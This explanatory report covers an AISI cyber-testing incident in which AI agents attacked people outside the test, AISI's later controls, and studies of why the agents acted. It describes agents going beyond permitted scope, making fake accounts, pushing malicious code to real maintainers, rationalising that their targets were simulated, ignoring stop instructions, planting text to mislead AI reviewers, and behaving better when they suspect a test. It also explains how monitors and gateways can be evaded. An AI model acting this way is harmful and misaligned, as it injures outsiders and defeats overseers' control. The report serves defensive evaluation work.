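AISI restarted most of its testing in the week of 28 September, about nine weeks after the alert. By then it had ended the default internet access that let the July agents reach strangers, and it had set up a language model to monitor tests as they ran. AISI still has the developers' cyber safeguards switched off when it measures how well a model can hack, which was the other risky condition in July.

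### What stopped, and for how long

AISI ended the July runs, paused its riskiest cyber tests and withdrew agents' internet access. These measures began and ended at different times, though accounts of the response tend to describe them as one.

| What AISI did | When it began | AISI's wording | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the July runs | 28 July, within an hour of the alert | "All evaluation runs were terminated" | Final |
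| Paused its riskiest cyber tests | 28 July or soon after | "we paused our highest-risk cyber evaluations" | Week of 28 September, for most testing |
| Withdrew internet access as the default | Announced 4 August, in place by 1 October | "actively justified rather than a default" | Open-ended |

In its 1 October post, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI wrote that it had committed in August to making three changes before resuming its highest-risk tests. Its August summary listed the same changes but did not make the restart depend on them.

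The pause didn't stop all of AISI's research on dangerous behaviour. On 28 September, AISI published a study that found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. AISI almost certainly did that work during the pause. Simulated pull requests don't reach real maintainers, so AISI could study the behaviour seen in July without repeating the risk.

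Nine weeks is still a long time for an institute that tries to test models before their release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI early access. The pause may be part of the reason, though this is only a guess from the dates, because AISI could not have run its riskiest hacking tests on the new model then.

AISI disconnected the machines involved in the incident from the internet on 28 July, when it isolated them, but the date of the general rule is less clear. On 4 August AISI wrote that it "will now" require staff to justify internet access, and on 1 October it wrote that it had made the change. The rule mattered mainly for the cyber ranges, since AISI already restricted network access in its other tests. Staff can still give an agent internet access if they can justify it.

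### Network controls and extra sandbox layers

AISI's first change was to put network controls on its cyber ranges. The usual design is a gateway between the test machine and the internet that blocks every connection except those to destinations on an approved list. This would have stopped the July agents from using Tor, the file-transfer service and the tunnelling companies, because nobody would have put those on a list of places to download hacking tools.

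GitHub is harder to deal with. Testers have a good reason to allow it, since programmers publish a lot of security software there. But the July agents registered false accounts on the site, opened a malicious pull request and left each other messages. A list of permitted sites that included GitHub would have allowed all of this.

This is presumably why AISI writes of "fine-grained" controls. A gateway can let an agent fetch a file from a site while stopping it from logging in or posting anything, but the gateway has to decrypt the traffic to tell these requests apart. The agent could still send out small amounts of data by putting them in the address of a page it requests. Testers can avoid the problem by copying the necessary tools into the closed network beforehand, so the agent doesn't need to contact GitHub.

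AISI also added layers to its sandboxes. No agent escaped AISI's sandboxes in July, so this change responds more to the incident at OpenAI, whose agents got out of a closed environment before they broke into Hugging Face. But AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a post from August 2025, presents sandboxing a model's actions as a way to limit its access to external systems, and the virtual machines AISI used in July did not limit that access.

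Closing the network also makes the sandbox more important. In July, a stuck agent could reach GitHub directly, so it had little reason to break out of its virtual machine. On a closed range, breaking out may be the only way to reach the internet. With extra layers of sandboxing, one flaw is no longer enough for an agent to escape, unless all the layers share it. For example, two containers on the same machine normally share the underlying operating system, and a flaw there could defeat both.

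In March, before the incident, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measures whether agents can break out of containers. AISI could use tests like these to measure how much protection each new layer adds.

### The live monitor

The second change was real-time monitoring, for which AISI uses a language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes how such monitors usually work. The monitoring model reviews the agent's commands and their output, its written reasoning, or both. If the monitor is supposed to block actions, it compares each command with the rules of the test before the software runs it, and the software runs only the commands that the monitor allows.

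AISI's general security monitoring in July could not detect the malicious pull request because it was inside an encrypted connection to GitHub. A monitor that reads the agent's commands can detect the pull request itself and can also be configured with the networks that are in scope, so detection doesn't depend on the agent doing something that looks odd from outside.

In a hacking test, however, such a monitor is likely to raise false alarms. If it had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 212,000 messages in the July exercise, it would have raised about 212 false alarms, or 11 for each of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Staff could probably have checked that many over a few days. But if the monitor had automatically blocked whatever it flagged, it would have interrupted legitimate work almost twice per run on average.

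Blocking could also leave testers unsure why a run failed, which is the problem AISI avoids by switching off cyber classifiers. The problem should be smaller than with a classifier, because the monitor can block actions based on their target and allow any attack that stays inside the range. AISI could also have the monitor pause a run until a person decides whether to allow the action, though this would slow the test.

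AISI had already published a study of monitors for coding agents in December 2025. On 23 July 2026, two days before the agents first went out of scope, it published lessons from stress-testing the monitors that AI companies use internally. It had no live monitor on its own cyber ranges at the time.

Monitors may also become less reliable as models change. Since May, AISI has tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent. Taylor and colleagues found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), posted with their paper on 2 December, cites the July incident as evidence that such oversight is needed. An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, so AISI is right to treat the monitor as one barrier among several.

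### Offline tests and responsibility for risk

AISI also redesigned tests so that agents can complete them offline. If testers supply the tools that agents used to download, one of AISI's two reasons for allowing open internet access no longer applies.

Some tests may need an agent to use a website or a code repository. Testers can simulate these too, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they replayed the July attack. Building a convincing copy of a large site such as GitHub would take much more work than connecting to the real one, and an agent might notice the difference.

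The promised check that each task can be solved by the intended route should be easy to automate for mistakes like the one in July. A short program could stop a test from starting if the range's intended entry point is on the list of forbidden systems.

AISI also changed its rules on who accepts a risk, meaning who has the authority to go ahead despite knowing what could still go wrong. The change responds to AISI's failure to reconsider open internet access as models became better at hacking.

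Making someone responsible for the decision gives that person a reason to check whether it is still right. This helps most if they must review the decision when new evidence appears. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, for example, could have triggered a review.

Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose chief technology officer had warned against relying on detection after the fact. AISI says the work covered both its security and how it makes decisions about risk. The NCSC's involvement is reassuring because it has long experience of defending networks, whereas AISI specialises in testing models. But the NCSC helped build the protections, so its involvement doesn't count as an independent inspection of them.

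AISI called all this the "first phase" of the work. It also said it could resume "most" of its testing, so some tests had still not restarted at the start of October.

### The July pull request in the new set-up

The malicious pull request illustrates how these protections should work together. Suppose AISI ran the same agent on the same range again, with the new protections in place. The outcome would depend heavily on AISI's settings, so this example describes how the layers ought to work, and only a trial could show whether they do.

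The first chance to prevent the attack comes before the agent starts. The July agent had the wrong prompt, which put the intended entry point out of bounds. Checking the task should catch this, and the run should not begin until someone has corrected the prompt. With the right prompt, the agent might have stayed inside the range, although some other agents overstepped even with correct instructions.

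If the error is missed, the agent gets stuck and tries to search GitHub for names from the fictional network. On an offline range, the search fails, so the agent does not find the repository with the matching name, which led it to the maintainer in July. Almost everything the agent did to outsiders that month followed from its GitHub search.

The attack could get further if a member of staff had justified giving the agent access to GitHub to download tools. The agent could then read public pages, make the same mistake about the developers and choose the same project. It would next need an account, but the gateway should block its connections to Tor and to the proxy it tried afterwards, and stop it from submitting GitHub's sign-up form. The monitor should flag the agent at about the same point, because it would be planning a false identity on a site where it has no permission to act.

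Even if the agent got access to an existing account, as some of the July agents did by finding a login that another agent had published, the gateway should still prevent it from posting the pull request. The monitor would also have another chance to catch the agent, because it could read the hidden dropper as the agent wrote it. If the agent responded to these refusals by trying to break out of its virtual machine, the extra sandbox layers would be a further barrier. The general security monitoring that caught the July agent would remain as a last resort.

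The gateway is probably the more dependable barrier against this attack. The July agent produced many arguments that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and a monitor reading them might accept them. The gateway would apply the same rules whatever the agent believed. The monitor is more useful against behaviour that nobody anticipated when writing the rules, such as an attack through a service that the gateway allows.

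Each of these barriers would act before the code reached GitHub, so the outcome would not depend on someone like Demir spotting the malware.

### What a closed test may miss

The main drawback of these changes is that a closed test may underestimate what a model can do for a real attacker. A model has little information about software flaws that researchers published after its training, and on a closed network it can't look them up. It also can't download a program that the testers didn't think to provide.

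This makes success on a closed range easier to interpret than failure. A model that succeeds offline could probably do at least as well with internet access, but one that fails might have succeeded if it had been able to look something up. AISI could measure the effect of internet access by running the same model on the same range with and without tightly controlled access, though it would need enough runs to separate the effect from chance.

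Open internet access can distort results in the other direction, because agents can help one another, as some did in July. Offline tests are less realistic, but they prevent this and so give a cleaner comparison between models.

In August AISI said it wanted its network controls to preserve the realism these tests need. It has since also worked to make the simulated networks more realistic. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from the hardest range AISI has built so far, one of a series it developed in consultation with the NCSC.

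An earlier AISI range, "The Last Ones", simulated a small company network with weak defences. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Zero Energy has stronger security, and AISI did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all their completed runs. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so AISI probably ran at least some of these tests after the restart.

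A network without a planted weakness is closer to what a real attacker faces, and this kind of realism doesn't put any outsider at risk. The results also suggest that AISI can still detect large advances in hacking ability under the new restrictions. When a model solves the hardest range every time, it hardly matters whether it would have done better with internet access. This matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its failures could mean either that it lacks the skill or that it needed something that wasn't available in the test.

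Zero Energy also makes it harder for AISI to keep its August promise to check that agents could solve each task by the intended route, because a range without a planted way in has no intended route in the same sense. Until somebody solves such a range, testers can't be sure that a solution exists. An agent that keeps failing may conclude that it has to look elsewhere, as some agents did in July. AISI therefore has a particularly strong reason to use strict network controls on its most realistic ranges.

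The models in these tests again had their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's published results cover only OpenAI models, though it expects to test other companies' models in future.

### Guidance for other testers

AISI published its October account partly to help other organisations that do similar work. Eleven days later it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI thinks developers most urgently need. The paper argues that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The summer's incidents support this, since the agents involved were being tested, not used by the public.

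The paper is part of AISI's work on the prime minister's 22 September commitment to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, but hopes agreed practices could later inform formal technical standards. For now, companies can ignore the advice. Anthropic's August rules for outside testers probably have more immediate force, because a tester that refuses them risks losing access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

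The Australian government published more specific advice on 12 November, in *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests of models with reduced or disabled safeguards. AISI's July exercise would have qualified under both categories. The guidance can't be attributed to AISI's incident alone, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular had reported similar problems by then. However, AISI had agreed in May to work with the Australian AI Safety Institute on good practice in testing.

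*Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, as AISI largely did in July. It also sensibly recommends short-lived credentials that testers can quickly revoke, but these would not have prevented the account sharing that month. The agents shared a login for a GitHub account that one of them had created, so AISI had not issued the login and could not revoke it directly.

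Another recommendation is to test emergency shutdown procedures, but the shutdown was the strongest part of AISI's response. AISI had more to gain from the advice on threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. A team that did this for the July ranges would have had to consider what a stuck agent might do with an open connection to GitHub.

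## What the October investigations mean for monitoring

A live monitor like the one AISI now uses can read an agent's commands, its written reasoning, or both. Two studies AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October suggest the reasoning is a poor basis for allowing an action. Mythos 5 often wrote, on bad evidence, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also kept attacking in situations where it correctly said, when researchers asked, that an attack would harm a real person.

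The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, but each did its own analysis. In both sets of experiments, the agents had no real internet access, so they couldn't reach anyone outside.

### Telling the model that its target was real

In AISI's study, Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July run from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. The model continued from a summary of its earlier work, so the researchers could change the information it had by editing that summary. They added up to 16 notes stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They also replaced the misleading words in the July summary that could have suggested a simulation.

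They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, repeating this 25 times for each number of notes. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope.

With about four notes in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But the notes made no difference to what it did. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs (95% Wilson interval 87 to 100%). AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model did not necessarily send malicious code in every run.

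The researchers next added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". This prevented attacks much better than the facts had, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). In one of them it noticed that the summary contradicted itself, then worked out how to disguise its code. A tester would normally put such a rule in the system message or the task, where a model might give it more weight, so 12% isn't a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would ignore an instruction placed there.

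OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. That result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

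### What the agent believed

In August AISI couldn't tell when the July agent had understood that its actions were real. The October investigations don't answer that question, but they give good reason to distrust what the agent wrote about it.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, which appeared in 90% of answers, was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Others were that the maintainer accepted their own changes within about a minute (45%) and that hardly anyone had downloaded the program (43%). Both are normal for a small project whose owner codes with AI.

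All of these bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. AISI sees this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which the model leans towards whatever would make its current approach acceptable. Some imbalance was to be expected, though, because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing for a true conclusion has less need of bad arguments. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made these mistakes more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

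Anthropic's September study of its own incidents includes a cleaner test. In the run where Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, the model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed the command outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task stopped it from doing so.

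This still doesn't prove that the model knew the truth and hid it. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak hints that this activity didn't match what the model wrote. The model did admit possible harm more often (27% of the time, up from 13%) when told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

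Mythos 5's answers also changed over time. When AISI asked about the maintainer after every turn in its runs with all 16 notes, the model answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had learned nothing to support this. Asking for the model's one true belief may not make much sense when its answer depends so heavily on when and how someone asks.

### Why a monitor shouldn't take the model's word

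For monitoring, the accuracy of an agent's claims matters more than the agent's sincerity. A monitor that accepts an agent's claim that the target is simulated can approve an attack on a real person for the same bad reasons the agent had.

Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on records of its own incidents. Its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, caught the other incidents but would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

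A monitor that searches the agent's reasoning for signs of concern would also miss many attacks. In AISI's replays of the July attack, the agent reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57% of the runs where it continued the attack, depending on the model.

It would be safer to treat "this is simulated" as a claim that needs outside evidence, such as the list of networks in scope. Anthropic's 79% result also suggests showing the monitor the raw output of commands without the agent's interpretation, because the copies did much better without the story the original agent had built up.

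Commands and files can also mislead a monitor that is a language model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the eight other July runs in which Mythos 5 went out of scope. In five of them, the agent expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the reviewer. The agent was trying to get past outsiders' tools, and AISI had no monitor on those runs, but the same trick could work on a monitor that reads the agent's code.

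Anthropic believes the safeguards on Fable 5 would have flagged the July attack immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises both October studies. However, AISI switches such filters off when it measures hacking.

### The summariser that refused

A model's reasoning can still reveal an attack. The Record reported in August that, during the July run, the smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning appeared at one point to refuse to help with plans that included social engineering, before it went back to summarising.

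AISI took the summariser's refusal as a sign of deceptive reasoning, but it is modest evidence. Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a summariser that regularly processes text about hacking has many opportunities to do so. The refusal is still some evidence because it mentioned social engineering as well as hacking, and only hacking was part of the assigned task. It doesn't show whether Mythos 5 thought the people it was deceiving were real.

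A refusal like this is a useful warning whatever its exact cause. But it also shows a weakness of relying on summaries, because if the summariser refuses, the record may lack the passage an investigator most needs. AISI avoided this problem in October by analysing the full reasoning.

The Record notes that Anthropic's own research has found that written reasoning is often inaccurate, while work by METR suggests that it can still be highly informative. These findings are compatible, and a sensible monitor could raise an alarm over suspicious reasoning without ever dismissing an alarm because the reasoning looks harmless.

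### Why an early alarm is worth more

Anthropic also replayed the July run from different points, and the results suggest that timing matters a great deal. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. But Bot Mutiny reports that from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays. Making it clear that the developers were real raised that to 5%.

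Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum". This would help explain why AISI's 16 notes had no effect, since AISI restarted the run at a point when the agent had already chosen its victim and prepared its code. The kind of edit may also matter, since AISI changed the information the model saw, while Anthropic's successful early edit changed the model's own thoughts. In the PyPI study, ordinary clues that the internet was real did little to change the model's behaviour, even before it had committed to its plan.

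Clear instructions had more effect, but it wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the PyPI run. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

A monitor that just warns the agent may therefore delay it only briefly. Blocking the action or ending the run would be more reliable, and the best time to do either is when the agent starts researching strangers, before it has a plan to defend.

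The July agent didn't stop on its own either. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic chart that divides the attack into four phases over nine compaction cycles. According to Bot Mutiny, the run ended when the agent used up its token budget while still pressuring the maintainers. If so, AISI's shutdown on 28 July ended the other runs still in progress but did not cut the main attack short.

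### How other models behaved in simulation

AISI's second experiment examined whether the July attack was specific to one model and one task. Järviniemi and colleagues used software to write 100 hacking scenarios and tested eight models on them, simulating every tool and website. Each scenario named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how far each model went towards a supply-chain attack on an outsider, from looking into a possible victim to trying to deliver malicious code.

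| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
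| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 is the worst of the eight models, but six of the eight tried to deliver an attack at least once. The rates come from agents that had already failed repeatedly, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would attempt an attack in ordinary work.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it considered an attack wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles such as those the July agents met when they tried to register accounts. A more capable model that was otherwise like GPT-5.5 might get past those obstacles. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

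GPT-6 Astra's 32% is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might behave better on the real internet.

AISI still recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The July agent said much the same about real people. OpenAI has also found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use, so they don't reliably indicate a test.

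### Better training or greater awareness of being tested

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in both studies. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. The newer models, which included Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and an internal research model, each did so at most 13% of the time. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at spotting alignment tests.

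The best evidence for Anthropic's explanation comes from its September study. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training, and that such reasoning had generally become less common across its public models. The study tested the proposed cause directly, but it measured how models reason rather than whether they attack strangers.

AISI found that models suspected tests more often as attacks fell. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its simulated runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. AISI's researchers also read Opus 5.5's reasoning in the July replays and found that suspecting a test generally led it not to attack. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might not behave well in a real job that doesn't look like one.

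Both explanations could be partly right, and the two organisations disagree less than XenoSpectrum's account of a dispute suggests. Anthropic says only that training may have helped, and AISI doesn't deny it. The newer models in the replays also had to continue from work that Mythos 5 had done, and they may have been suspicious of a half-finished attack that they wouldn't have questioned if it had been their own idea.

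More realistic simulations would help, and AISI is working on them. Researchers could also limit the comparison of attack rates to runs where the model never mentions a test, although a model can suspect one without writing it down.

Until then, the low figures are a weak reason to monitor newer models less closely. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1% and 0.3% in AISI's scenarios, but both took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's simulated challenge, which had no permitted solution. The tests measured different things, and the gap between their results shows how much a low rate can depend on the scenario.

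### METR's independent review

Both October studies come from organisations with a stake in the findings, because AISI ran the July tests and Anthropic built the model. Both studies also relied heavily on Anthropic's models to classify the results, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic could not check all of these classifications by hand.

METR's review is meant to provide an outside view. Its scope was still undecided when AISI announced the plan on 4 August. On 23 October, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with METR, so the review was still in progress. Neither October study contains any findings from it.

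METR has also done other work on Anthropic's models that is easy to confuse with this review. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, covers the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with METR. On 20 October METR also published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

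AISI's October paper doesn't specify what "relevant access" includes. With the transcripts alone, METR could check AISI's count of unsanctioned actions and its interpretation of the model's behaviour. METR would also need to speak to the staff and see their records to judge why AISI left the internet open and had nobody watching the runs.
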